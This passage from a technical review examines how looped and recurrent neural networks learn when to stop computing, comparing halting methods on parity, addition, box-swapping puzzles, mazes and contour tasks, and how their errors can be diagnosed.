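There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the test on harder inputs. The public re-implementation *PonderNet Parity Task Experiment* uses vectors of only eight elements, to save training time, and draws its training and validation data from the same distribution. *PonderBayes*, the code for an unpublished follow-up by the developer thesofakillers, includes an "extrapolation" mode, but the project page gives no accuracies or step counts. The original result, which people cite as evidence for learned halting on harder problems, therefore comes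 from ten seeds run by one group.

Recent work on looped transformers has not established how many steps learned halting takes on longer parity problems. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* reports learned gates that average 1.42 to 2.37 steps on strings of 1 to 40 bits, with about 99% accuracy, but doesn't test them on longer strings. Fan and colleagues study parity beyond the training lengths, but they tie the number of steps to the length in training, so their results don't show what a halting head would do.

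The closest recent success is on a harder task related to parity. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a puzzle with five boxes, each holding a different item. Each move either swaps the contents of two boxes or does nothing, and the network has to work out the final arrangement. An odd number of swaps can never produce the same arrangement as an even number, so the final arrangement determines the parity of the number of swaps. The network has to keep track of 120 possible arrangements, while parity needs only two states.

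The model is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, modified so that its middle eight layers repeat. It was trained on problems with at most 32 moves, and its answer after step $k$ had to match the arrangement after move $k$. The existing output layer also learned to answer yes or no to whether the computation was finished. In testing, the model returns its answer from the first step where the probability of "yes" is above 0.5, provided that it is also above 0.5 in at least six of the eight steps starting there. The model runs a few steps past that one to check this.

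On sequences of 512 moves, the "yes" signal stayed near zero until about step 512 and then rose sharply. The network got all five boxes right in 92.9% of cases, averaged over six training runs. With the step count fixed at 512, it scored 93.2%, so the learned stopping rule lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 16 points in both cases. That would fit five nearly perfect runs and one at about 60%, with the weak run's errors coming mostly from the repeated computation rather than the stopping rule.

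Here the halt step extrapolated to 16 times the largest number of steps in training, so the head had not merely learned a fixed stopping time. The design can't distinguish halting based on input size from halting because the answer is ready, since training ties one step to each move and the two always coincide.

The network also had much more supervision than PonderNet, which learned from final answers alone. It received the correct arrangement for intermediate steps and a label for whether it had finished. The method also rescales the internal state after each step to keep its size constant. In a related version of the task, with training on up to 16 moves, removing this rescaling cut the usable range from at least 16 times the training length to less than 2.2 times. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without intermediate labels, using the model's own answers to shorter problems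 in their place. It reached 85% on 256 moves, where guessing gets 20%, but the test supplied the number of steps and measured only the repeated computation. It therefore does not show whether a halting head could learn to stop correctly from final answers alone.

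## Step counts on longer additions

Results on decimal addition give some evidence that a halting head trained only on final answers can learn to run longer than it did in training. An earlier experiment on binary addition is a useful comparison because the researchers supplied the number of steps.

### Supplying the number of steps

Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of up to 19 digits. For two numbers of $n$ digits, they ran the looped block $n$ times and compared only the final answer with the correct sum. On numbers about ten digits longer than any in training, these models still answered almost perfectly. Ordinary transformers with a similar total depth, which wrote the sum one symbol at a time, failed at that length.

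The network never received intermediate results, but it was trained at every depth from 1 to 19. A 10-digit sum had to be right after ten steps and a 9-digit sum after nine, so the same block had to work both as the last step of one problem and as a middle step of another. Fan and colleagues argue that this favors a step the network can reuse on longer problems.

In tests, they chose the number of steps in two ways. The first, which they use for their main results, continues the training rule and runs an $n$-digit sum for $n$ steps. They call this rule an oracle, but it uses only the length of the problem. Oracle accuracy, as defined earlier, requires the right answer.

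The second rule picks the step at which the network is most confident. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible symbol in each of the $m$ places of the answer. The rule takes the highest probability in each place and chooses the step

$$T = \arg\min_{1 \le t \le T_{\max}} \left( -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \max_s p_i^{(t)}(s) \right)$$

If the highest probability is 0.8 in every place at step 10 and 0.99 at step 25, the scores are 0.22 and 0.01, so the rule selects step 25 over step 10. Applying the rule requires running the network to $T_{\max}$, so it saves no computation.

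Fan and colleagues applied the confidence rule to each problem separately or to all test problems of the same length together. The second version again assumes that problems of the same length need the same number of steps. On addition, the two versions do almost equally well because the network keeps its answer for a while after reaching it. On parity, the network doesn't keep its answer, and choosing a step for each problem separately works less well.

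The supplied step count contains a lot of information about the task. To supply it, the designer has to know how the solution's length grows with the input. In training, the count sets the pace at which the network has to work. In tests, it acts as a size rule that counts the digits correctly at any length. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the count is an extra requirement, but consider it weaker than needing worked solutions.

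The step count does not fully determine how the network adds. The hand-built solution shifts the whole sum one place at every step, so one extra step would put every digit in the wrong place. The trained network's answer stays correct after extra steps, so the network must be using a somewhat different method.

Even with the step count supplied, training doesn't reliably produce a network that extrapolates. Kuo and colleagues repeated this kind of training on binary addition with 32 random seeds. Running for $n$ steps gave an average accuracy of 14.3% on 20 to 60 digits. Oracle accuracy was only 22.1% overall, and it was above 90% at 20 digits but not at 25. Some runs extrapolated much further than others. Fan and colleagues averaged five runs, and it isn't clear why those runs did so much better.

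Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on their box-swapping puzzle when they gave a network the right number of steps but only final answers. After training on up to 16 moves, its accuracy fell more than halfway to chance by about 24 moves. Their main method also supplied the intermediate arrangements, and it extrapolated much further.

### Letting the network choose

Ibrahimli and colleagues replaced the supplied step count with a PonderNet-style halting head. Their network is a single transformer layer, applied repeatedly to states of 128 numbers. It reads and writes sums as text with the lowest digit first, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32+81=14. This makes the task easier because carries then travel in the direction the network writes. The network writes one answer digit at a time and halts separately for each. It receives the input only before the first step, and training scores only the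 answer.

The network also has no position labels, which usually mark where each symbol stands in a transformer's input, and leaving them out may have helped. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer to track five objects through 2 to 10 swaps, with one step per swap. On 11 to 19 swaps, it got 90.6% of the final arrangements right without position labels and 18.0% with standard ones. However, labels designed for arithmetic can work on longer inputs. Ibrahimli and colleagues cite a system that labels each digit's place in its number and generalized from 20 digits in training to 100 in tests.

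They trained networks to add numbers of up to 10, 20 and 40 digits, and tested every combination of lengths for the two numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy, averaged over all lengths of the shorter number, stayed above 99% when the longer number had up to 13, 34 and 72 digits respectively.

This average is lenient because most combinations pair a long number with a shorter one. At 72 digits, accuracy averages 99.5% across 143 combinations. If all the errors fell on sums of two 72-digit numbers, accuracy on those sums could be below 30%. The errors are unlikely to be that concentrated, but the average doesn't guarantee 99% accuracy when both numbers are long.

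The number of steps before halting grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. Graves had seen similar growth within the training range, on numbers of up to five digits. His most efficient ACT networks took about one more step there for each extra digit.

Ibrahimli and colleagues plot halt steps of up to roughly 40, 60 and 140 for the three networks, on answers of about 30, 60 and 100 digits. Assuming that halt steps grow linearly with answer length, one can estimate how long each network ran at the edge of its accurate range.

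| Digits in training | Above 99% up to | Estimated halt step there | Training cap | Test cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 13 digits | about 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 to 20 | 34 digits | 35 to 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 1 to 40 | 72 digits | 90 to 100 | 55 | 200 |

Only the network trained on up to 40 digits clearly exceeded its training cap on steps while still adding correctly. It never ran for more than 55 steps in training, but it needed more than 90 for the longest sums it could add reliably. The 20-digit network also exceeded its cap of 40 steps, but perhaps only on sums long enough that its accuracy had dropped. The 10-digit network stayed below its cap throughout.

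The cap is higher than the number of steps the network was effectively trained for, because a network gets little training at steps it rarely reaches. The 20-digit network probably finished its longest training sums in fewer than 30 steps. If so, a run of 35 steps would be longer than almost all of its training runs, even though it was under the cap.

### The computation frontier

To find out what the steps were doing, Ibrahimli and colleagues examined the 20-digit network after every step. Each answer digit has its own internal state, from which the network predicts that digit. They applied the network's output layer to this state at each step to see when it gave the correct digit a high probability. The first digit became readable early, and each later digit became readable later. On a plot of steps against digits, the boundary between unreadable and readable digits is a diagonal line,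 which they call the computation frontier. If $k$ is the position of a digit, counting from 0, and $\tau(k)$ is the step at which it becomes readable, then roughly

$$\tau(k) \approx \alpha k + \beta_0$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of extra steps per digit and $\beta_0$ is the step at which the first digit becomes readable.

Take 58 + 67 = 125, which the network reads and writes as 85+76=521. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta_0$ is 3, and the conditional halt probability for each digit is 0.01 until the step after the digit becomes readable, when it jumps to 0.6. These numbers are made up, but the order of events follows the experiment.

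| Digit to write | Calculation | Readable from | Halts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 + 7 = 15, carry 1 | step 3 | step 4 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, carry 1 | step 4 | step 5 |
| 1 | the carried 1 | step 5 | step 6 |

For the first digit, the accumulated halting probability rises from about 3% after three steps to 61% after four, which passes the 20% threshold, so the network writes 5 at step 4. It then starts again from step 1 for the second digit, with the 5 now part of the text. The first digit was readable at step 3, but the second becomes readable only at step 4. The halting probability rises at step 5, and the network writes 2. The last digit takes one step more than the second. A head that always stopped at step 4 would get the first two digits right but have to guess the third.

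The reported halt step is the largest among the digits, which would be 6 here, while the three runs add up to 15 steps. For a 35-digit answer whose last digit takes 35 to 40 steps, the total would be around 700, so the total grows much faster than the reported halt step.

Two other measurements followed the same diagonal. Each digit's internal state changed most around the step when that digit became readable. A simple classifier could also identify the digit's position in the answer from this state, but only around that step. Each step needed its own classifier, because a single one for all steps didn't work. The network therefore doesn't seem to attach a permanent position label to each digit.

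The later digits probably don't need their extra steps for carrying. When the network works out the last digit of 521, it has already written the 2. The digits added in the 2's column were 5 and 6, which make 11, so a 1 must have been carried in to make 12. That gives the next carry without going back to the first column. The same is true for every digit, so carrying never requires looking back more than one column. Finding the right column is harder without position labels, and a network that moved along one column per step would produce a diagonal frontier. This would also explain why sums with long chains of carries were about as accurate as other sums until the network neared its limit.

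### Whether halting deserves the credit

Ibrahimli and colleagues conclude that adaptive halting helps the network add longer numbers. Their main evidence is that a network without a halting head, which always ran for 40 steps, learned the training lengths but did far worse than the halting networks on 21 to 30 digits. Too few steps probably does not explain the gap, since the halting network seems to finish sums of that size in fewer than 40.

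The comparison includes only one run of the fixed network, a serious weakness because looped transformers vary so much between runs. In the larger experiment on binary addition by Kuo and colleagues, fixed steps did slightly better than a PonderNet-style head. Networks trained with 20 fixed steps averaged 34.2% oracle accuracy on 20 to 60 digits, compared with 29.4% for the head. The spread between runs was also twice as large with the head, at 15.1 percentage points against 7.4. A head trained by reward did better than both, at 45.0%. These networks produced all the digits at once and had a single halt step for the whole sum, so the benefit in the decimal experiment may have come from halting separately for each digit.

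The benefit could also come from how halting changes training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separates two roles of a halting mechanism, shaping the computation during training and choosing when to read the answer. In the decimal experiment, the PonderNet loss adds a small penalty for every further step, which favors computing early digits early. The fixed network only has to be right at step 40, and it can get there without working through the digits in order.

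Reading every digit of the halting network's output at step 40 would help separate the role of halting in training from its role in testing. If the network still added 30-digit numbers correctly, choosing when to stop during testing would matter less than how the network was trained. Ibrahimli and colleagues don't report such a test.

The evidence about the frontier is observational, as they acknowledge. The rise in halting after a digit becomes readable is consistent with a readiness signal, but a head that tracked the digit's position and stopped later for later positions would produce the same pattern. One could test this by altering a state so that its digit becomes readable a few steps late and checking whether halting also happens later.

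All the reported halt steps also depend on the threshold of 0.2. Under this threshold, a digit can run for 90 steps only if its conditional halt probability averages less than about 0.25% before the last step. The 40-digit network apparently kept the probability that low on sums much longer than those in its training, but Ibrahimli and colleagues don't show how other thresholds would perform.

The scoring ignores whether the network ends its answer properly, so a network that wrote 35 correct digits and then kept going would get full marks. Kuo and colleagues count such an answer as wrong, so accuracies from the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The decimal accuracies and frontier plots come from one trained network per range, whereas the training curves average three.

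### Why accuracy still drops

Accuracy falls gradually past 13, 34 and 72 digits. Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the caps on the number of steps, the prior's bias toward short runs, and drift in the frontier or in how the network reads its answers. They also warn against treating the results as evidence that learned halting can never reach twice the training length.

The test caps are unlikely to be responsible, because the plotted halt steps stay well below them even on the longest sums. The training caps don't fit the pattern well either. The 10-digit network had a training cap of 50 steps, far more than it needed, but extrapolated least, to 1.3 times its training length. The 40-digit network ran far past its training cap and reached 1.8 times its training length.

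The prior fits the results better. Its average run was 2 steps for the 10-digit network, 4 for the 20-digit network and 8 for the 40-digit network. With the same weight $\beta = 0.01$ on the prior, the penalty for each further step was about 0.007, 0.003 and 0.001 respectively. Networks with a smaller penalty extrapolated more. But they also trained on longer additions, and the 40-digit network trained for nearly twice as many updates, so the prior may explain little of the difference.

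Drift could cause errors in two ways. The head might stop the network before the digits become readable. Or the state might gradually change until the output layer decodes it incorrectly, in which case more steps wouldn't help. Forced exits at later steps could distinguish these cases, but the decimal experiment didn't include any.

Jung and colleagues varied the number of steps on their swap task, using a single network trained with one step per swap. On 20 to 40 swaps, the network got 20.0% of the arrangements right with one step per swap, 29.4% with a quarter more steps, and 24.4% with three steps per swap. On 40 to 80 swaps, accuracy stayed at or near zero however long the network ran. Running somewhat longer corrected some answers just beyond the training range, but on the longest problems the repeated computation itself had failed.

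## Step counts on larger mazes and longer contours

ACT failed on the harder parity test, but it has done better on images. Networks with ACT ran for more steps on longer contours and larger mazes, and they solved many that were harder than any in training. On the contours, however, they used no more steps than training allowed. Tests of other maze solvers show that a maze can become harder without getting larger, in ways that extra steps don't fix.

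### When a person chooses the number of steps

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained convolutional networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 cells and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 × 13. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, so they can process a larger maze without new weights. Each network takes an image of the maze as input and marks the pixels on the shortest route. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

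Networks trained and tested with more steps solved more of the larger mazes. Those that always ran for four steps solved 12.7%, those with ten solved 29.7%, and those with twenty solved about half. An ordinary network as deep as the ten-step one solved 22.5%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the twenty-step networks for five more steps without retraining, accuracy rose above 70%.

The networks had no halting head. Schwarzschild and colleagues set the maximum number of steps and took the answer from the step with the highest average confidence across all pixels. Fan and colleagues later used a similar rule for addition. The choice of step matters because a network may not keep a correct answer. In one example, a network trained with six steps found the correct route at step 7, kept it at step 8, and got a few pixels wrong at step 9. Schwarzschild and colleagues end their paper by asking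 whether networks like these could learn when to stop.

### Letting ACT choose

Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, added ACT to convolutional networks that repeat a block. They used the same kind of mazes and a second task, PathFinder. Each PathFinder image contains two long dashed contours, some shorter distractors and two small disks. The network decides whether the disks are at the two ends of the same contour. Guessing is correct 50% of the time.

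The training contours had 9, 14 or 18 segments, and the test contours had 21 or 24. The training mazes were 9 × 9 or 15 × 15, and the test mazes were 19 × 19 or 25 × 25. Veerabadran and colleagues mixed several difficulty levels in training so that the networks would need different numbers of steps and be less likely to use the same number for every image.

The halting head produces one score for the whole image:

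$$p_t = \sigma\left(\max_{x,y}\; c(h_{t-1})_{x,y}\right)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous step, $c$ is a small trained filter that gives one number for each position $(x,y)$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The position with the strongest signal sets the score. Unlike the average Kuo and colleagues use, a maximum lets a single position raise the score while the rest of the image is unfinished. The image of a 25 × 25 maze has 2.4 times as many positions as that of a 15 × 15 maze, so a false signal could arise in more places. Veerabadran and colleagues don't report whether this caused early stopping.

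The comparison covers seven combinations of network and stopping rule, and the networks all have about the same number of trained weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Stopping rule | Contours, 9–18 | Contours, 21 | Contours, 24 | Mazes, 9 and 15 | Mazes, 19 | Mazes, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-30 | none, 30 separate layers | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
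| Repeated ResNet-30 | ACT | 49.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hConvGRU, stable variant | no ACT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 78.3 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| hConvGRU | as many steps as in training | 89.7 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 5.3 |
| hConvGRU | stop when the state settles | 89.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
| ConvGRU | ACT | 95.3 | 82.6 | 74.1 | 98.4 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
| LocRNN | ACT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 50.0 |

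ACT did not help the repeated ResNet, which failed even on the training levels. The networks that learned both tasks have gates, which are trained controls over how much of the state each step replaces. LocRNN, the study's new design, also has a second group of units, modeled on connections between neurons in the visual cortex. It did best on all four harder tests, though on the largest mazes its lead over ConvGRU was smaller than the standard error of each result, about four points.

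Both ACT networks took more steps on longer contours. They typically took four to six steps on contours of 9 segments. On contours of 21 and 24 segments, LocRNN mostly took nine steps and ConvGRU took up to seven. On the harder mazes, Veerabadran and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the halt step and the correct route's length in pixels.

Image size can't explain the extra steps on longer contours, because every PathFinder image is 160 × 160 pixels. The head could still have responded to the total length of contour in the image. The maze correlation is weaker evidence against a size rule, because larger mazes tend to have longer routes. It would be stronger if it also held among mazes of the same size.

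LocRNN's internal activity suggests that it traces the contour from both disks at once and decides based on whether the two traces meet. A head that takes a maximum over positions is well suited to detecting a meeting point anywhere in the image. But when the disks lie on different contours, the traces never meet, so the head needs another signal, such as a trace reaching the end of its contour or the time elapsed. Comparing halt steps on connected and unconnected pairs of the same length would help show which signal it uses.

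LocRNN mostly stopped at nine steps on contours of both 21 and 24 segments, while its accuracy fell by seven points. Some of the errors may have come from halting too early, if the longer contours needed a tenth step. Tracing may also have become less reliable as the contours got longer. Forcing the model to exit at steps 10 to 12 could help separate these explanations.

### Whether the runs went beyond training

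Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that their networks handled harder images by using "more recurrent computation than was ever used during training". For contours, this is true at most in a limited sense, because training allowed up to 12 steps and typical test runs took at most nine.

The claim could still hold if it refers to the steps the networks actually took on training images, since later steps get little training. The paper compares the nine steps with the steps taken on easy training images, but the relevant comparison is with the hardest ones, which had 18 segments. Even if the claim is read this way, the networks went only a few steps past their usual range. The addition network trained on up to 40 digits went much further, well past its training cap.

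The maze runs may have gone further beyond training, but this can't be checked in the same way because neither the paper nor a dissertation that repeats the study (Veerabadran, 2024, *Comparing human and machine visual perception*) gives a training limit for mazes. The paper reports that the networks halted later on the longer test mazes than on the shorter training mazes.

Indirect evidence suggests that the larger mazes needed longer runs. hConvGRU solved 16.2% of the 19 × 19 mazes when it ran for as many steps as in training. The same design solved 50.3% with the rule that waits for the state to settle, most likely because the rule let it run for longer.

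The other comes from LocRNN's filters, which are five pixels wide in the maze task. Each step can therefore carry information at most two pixels in any direction, apart from whatever the normalization layers spread across the image. At that speed, information takes about 25 steps to cross the largest test mazes and about 15 to cross the largest training mazes. Not every maze requires information to cross it, but a network that stopped after a few steps couldn't solve the ones that do.

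### Waiting for the state to settle

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that needs no halting head. It stops hConvGRU once the change in its state from one step to the next falls below a tenth of the change between the first two states. The rule barely reduced accuracy on the training levels, but on the longer contours accuracy fell to exactly 50%, which is chance.

The stopping rule must be at least partly responsible, because hConvGRU scored 64.2% and 58.4% on the same contours when it ran for as many steps as in training. The results are weaker evidence that learned halting is better in general, because ACT and the settling rule ran on different networks and hConvGRU learned the contour task in only one of three training runs.

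Veerabadran and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. First, someone has to decide how small a change is small enough, and no threshold is sure to work on new data. On mazes, for instance, the output barely changes during the first few steps because the network is still marking every pixel as off the route. A rule that looks for stability could stop there. Second, many capable networks never settle. A state is sure to settle if every step $F$ brings any two states closer together:

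$$\|F(h_t) - F(h_{t-1})\| < \lambda\, \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

Networks with this property are hard to train on difficult problems, and a halting head doesn't require that property. The second reason fits the results better. The example of a blank early output concerns mazes, where the settling rule did much better than the training step count.

Even a network that satisfied the inequality would have trouble with this rule on harder problems. If each step multiplies the change by at most $\lambda$, the change falls below a tenth of its first value after at most about $\ln 10 / \ln(1/\lambda)$ further steps. The limit is 11 steps for $\lambda = 0.8$ and 22 for $\lambda = 0.9$, however large the maze is. The settling rule therefore limits the number of steps, much as a minimum halting score does in ACT.

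A network can also solve a maze without ever settling. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) examined two trained maze solvers from earlier work, neither of which has a halting head. DT-Net, from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, is trained to avoid overthinking. PI-Net is trained to reach the same result from different starting states.

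After 3,000 steps, DT-Net's state was alternating between two points on 79 of 100 mazes of 9 × 9 cells and on 98 of 100 mazes of 49 × 49. The size of the change between steps then stays constant, so a rule that stops the network once the change shrinks would never stop it. Both points give the same answer, and DT-Net solved these mazes correctly. PI-Net's state always settled, but its answers on large mazes were sometimes wrong.

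A halting rule could instead compare states two steps apart, which would detect the two-point cycles. But in a few larger mazes DT-Net's state alternated between two loops, which this comparison could miss. Halting when the answer stops changing would avoid both problems, although this rule could still stop the network during the blank early steps that Veerabadran and colleagues describe.

Stopping each pixel separately can also make the network fail if the pixels stop too early. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested the published DT-Net on 32 mazes of 9 × 9 cells. The network solved none of them when they froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer appeared, but solved all 32 when they froze it four steps later. The rest of the network still needed those pixels to keep computing after their own answers were right.

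### Making a maze harder without enlarging it

Most tests of maze solvers change only the size of the maze. Standard mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells, and the start is always a dead end. Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net and PI-Net on larger mazes, then changed these two features as well. Both networks had trained only on standard 9 × 9 mazes.

With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested, up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse above 59 × 59, and its accuracy was the same after 1,000 steps as after 3,000. Running for longer never lowered the accuracy of either network in these tests, so the exact stopping step matters less for them than for the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, as long as the run is long enough.

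The other two changes caused trouble at every size:

- When the start had more than one way out, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The share of failures stayed roughly the same on larger mazes, and more steps didn't remove them.
- When the mazes contained loops, the accuracy of both networks fell quickly as the loops became more common. DT-Net's answers stopped changing after 30 steps.

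DT-Net seems to fail on mazes with loops because it learned something close to dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly blocks off any cell with only one open neighbor, except the start and the goal. This leaves only the correct route in a maze without loops, but a loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place. Knutson and colleagues ran this method on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, and DT-Net's output matched the method's on 98.8% of them, including many where both were wrong. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a research note from work at the AI safety organization FAR AI, describes the same behavior in a separately trained network of this design.

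Dead-end filling works just as well when the start has several ways out, but DT-Net, despite its resemblance to that algorithm, often fails on such mazes. These failures follow no obvious pattern. Sometimes the network misses one or two pixels, and sometimes a large part of the route.

Dead-end filling also shows why the number of steps a maze needs doesn't have to match its size or route length. If every dead end loses one cell per step, the filling is finished when the deepest side branch is gone, however long the route is. Take two made-up 9 × 9 mazes. The first has a 60-cell route and its deepest side branch is 5 cells, so it takes 5 steps. The second has a route of only 10 cells but a side branch 40 cells deep, so it takes 40 steps.

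For a network that works this way, a halt step that followed route length would be wrong on both mazes. LocRNN may solve mazes differently, so the correlation between its halt step and route length could still reflect the computation it needed. Judging a halt step therefore requires knowing roughly what the repeated block computes.

Testing on larger mazes shows whether a network can extend a method it has learned, but little about whether that method is right for other kinds of maze. DT-Net solved every standard 99 × 99 maze in the test but failed on 28% of 9 × 9 mazes with a different kind of starting point. Running for longer didn't help, so a halting head could not have fixed most of these errors. On mazes with loops, a halting head might even make errors harder to notice. Dead-end filling makes no further changes once only the route and the loops remain, so a head that responds to a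 finished computation would stop normally on a wrong answer.

The same limit applies to the ACT results. Veerabadran and colleagues took their mazes from the standard collection, so their 86.8% and 50.0% measure how the networks handle larger mazes that have no loops and start at dead ends. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their chess experiment, where extra steps brought only modest gains. They measured difficulty by puzzle rating, which they say may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

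Knutson and colleagues suggest that networks like DT-Net may learn the simplest method that fits their training data. They connect the failures to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains capable in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. They tried more varied training as a remedy, using 9 × 9 mazes with different numbers of loops to train new networks. Even a very small number of loops greatly improved accuracy across the full range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. But with more loops in training, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

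## Stopping too early: measurement, causes and training remedies

Many errors on longer additions, contours and mazes may occur either because the halting head stopped the network too soon or because the repeated block never reached the right answer. Forcing an exit at every step can distinguish between these two causes.

One long run per input is usually enough to test several stopping rules. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala ran Ouro through all four loops on every question, stored the results, and applied each stopping rule to them afterwards. On 600 questions, actually stopping the computation early gave exactly the same halt steps and answers as this method. The method wouldn't work for the decimal addition network of Ibrahimli and colleagues, which writes one digit at a time. A digit written at a different step can change all the later ones, so the experimenter would have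 to run the network again for each stopping rule.

### Sorting the errors

Suppose a made-up network may take up to eight steps, and forced exits on ten inputs give these results.

| Input | Steps at which the answer is right | Halt step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 8 | 4 | right |
| 2 | 3 to 8 | 3 | right |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 5 | right |
| 4 | 5 to 8 | 6 | right |
| 5 | 5 to 8 | 4 | stopped too early |
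| 6 | 6 to 8 | 4 | stopped too early |
| 7 | 7 and 8 | 5 | stopped too early |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | 6 | stopped too late |
| 9 | none | 5 | never right |
| 10 | none | 8 | never right |

Policy accuracy is 40% and oracle accuracy is 80%. Premature halting accounts for 30 points of the 40-point gap, and overthinking for the other 10. A better stopping rule could not fix the last two inputs. Inputs 7 and 9 both halt at step 5 with a wrong answer, but only input 7 would benefit from more steps. This network would be more accurate without a halting head, since always running to step 8 would give 70%.

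"Never right" here means never right within eight steps. The network might get input 10 right at step 12, so any oracle accuracy must be reported with its search range. Oracle accuracy can also overstate a network's ability on yes-or-no questions, because a network that guessed independently at random at each of eight steps would be right at least once on 99.6% of them. Lucky guesses hardly affect oracle accuracy when the answers are long, such as a 20-digit sum.

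Some published results already allow part of this sorting. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, a network with a learned gate scored 75.4% on arithmetic expressions when it stopped after an average of 1.59 steps, and 76.1% when it always ran for six. Stopping early therefore lowered its score by only 0.7 percentage points. A network of the same design trained without a gate scored 100% at six steps, which suggests that training with the gate had damaged the computation itself.

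*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) reports how often several puzzle-solving networks halt on a wrong answer. One of them, TRM, stopped before its step cap on 85.8% of Sudoku puzzles, and 2.37% of those stops were wrong, which is about 2 in every 100 puzzles overall. TRM failed on about 16 in every 100. The other 14 failures were runs that reached the cap without a solution, so premature halting explains at most an eighth of the total. On mazes, TRM nearly always stopped before the cap and failed on only 3.6%. Almost all of those failures were wrong stops, but forced exits would be needed to find out how many TRM would have corrected with more steps.

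The same test works on language models that reason in text. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), letting the model finish its reasoning corrected 42.4% of the wrong early answers under one stopping signal and 54.8% under another.

### An early diagnosis in text generators

Networks that write text also tend to stop too soon when the correct output is longer than any in training. They usually learn to stop by producing an end token, a special symbol that finishes the output. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, investigated whether learning to stop also made the networks worse at choosing what to write. They trained some networks with an end token and others without one. In the main tests, they ended every output at the correct length, so neither kind of network had to decide when to stop.

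The first task used strings of two kinds of brackets, where the network has to remember which kind to close next. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. With brackets nested up to six deep, for example, the networks trained on 184 to 228 symbols and were tested on 1,840 to 2,280. Those trained with an end token scored 68%, and those trained without one scored 98%. The scores with and without an end token were 60% and 86% for nesting up to four deep, and 68% and 96% for nesting up to eight. All the networks closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths.

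The second task, SCAN, is to translate instructions such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. Newman and colleagues trained networks on sequences up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. The table gives the median percentage of entirely correct sequences over five runs. An LSTM is an older recurrent design.

| Network and longest training sequence | Trained with end token, stops by itself | Trained with end token, correct length supplied | Trained without end token, correct length supplied |
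|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| LSTM, 24 actions | 8 | 46 | 57 |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |

Supplying the correct length prevents stopping errors, which accounts for nearly all of the transformer's improvement. The correct length barely helped the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions. That LSTM improved only when it was trained without the end token, so training with the token had apparently made it choose worse actions. About 80% of the test sequences for the 22-action networks involve a kind of instruction missing from training, which may explain why even their best scores are modest.

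Newman and colleagues blame two patterns in the networks' internal states. On the bracket task, the states of networks with an end token were spread out by position in the string, which they call a length manifold. On longer strings, the states went past the end of this spread, where the network no longer moved reliably from one state to the next. On SCAN, the state stopped moving between clusters once the end token had become the most probable symbol, which they call a length attractor. When the network was prevented from writing the token, the state still didn't move between clusters, and the network tended to repeat its last action or add irrelevant ones. The evidence for both patterns comes from two-dimensional plots of the states, which on SCAN capture less than a third of the variation.

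The benefit of leaving out the end token did not clearly carry over to German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain other clues to their length, which a network can pick up with or without an end token.

A network without an end token also needs another way to determine when to stop. On the bracket task, a simple classifier trained afterwards on the network's states could partly do this. It was 92% to 100% accurate at recognizing where the long strings could end, compared with 90% to 97% for the same kind of classifier on networks trained with an end token. Training without the token therefore did not remove the information about where a string could end.

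### Four ways to choose the training steps

Kuo and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of stopping in looped transformers on longer inputs. They trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths of 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60. Besides binary addition, they used three other tasks:

- Dyck-1, a task on nested brackets of one kind.
- Unique Set, which lists the different symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance.
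- Copy, which repeats the input.

For each method, 32 networks were trained on addition and 18 on each of the other tasks, with varying random seeds. An answer counts as correct only if the whole output is right, including the end token.

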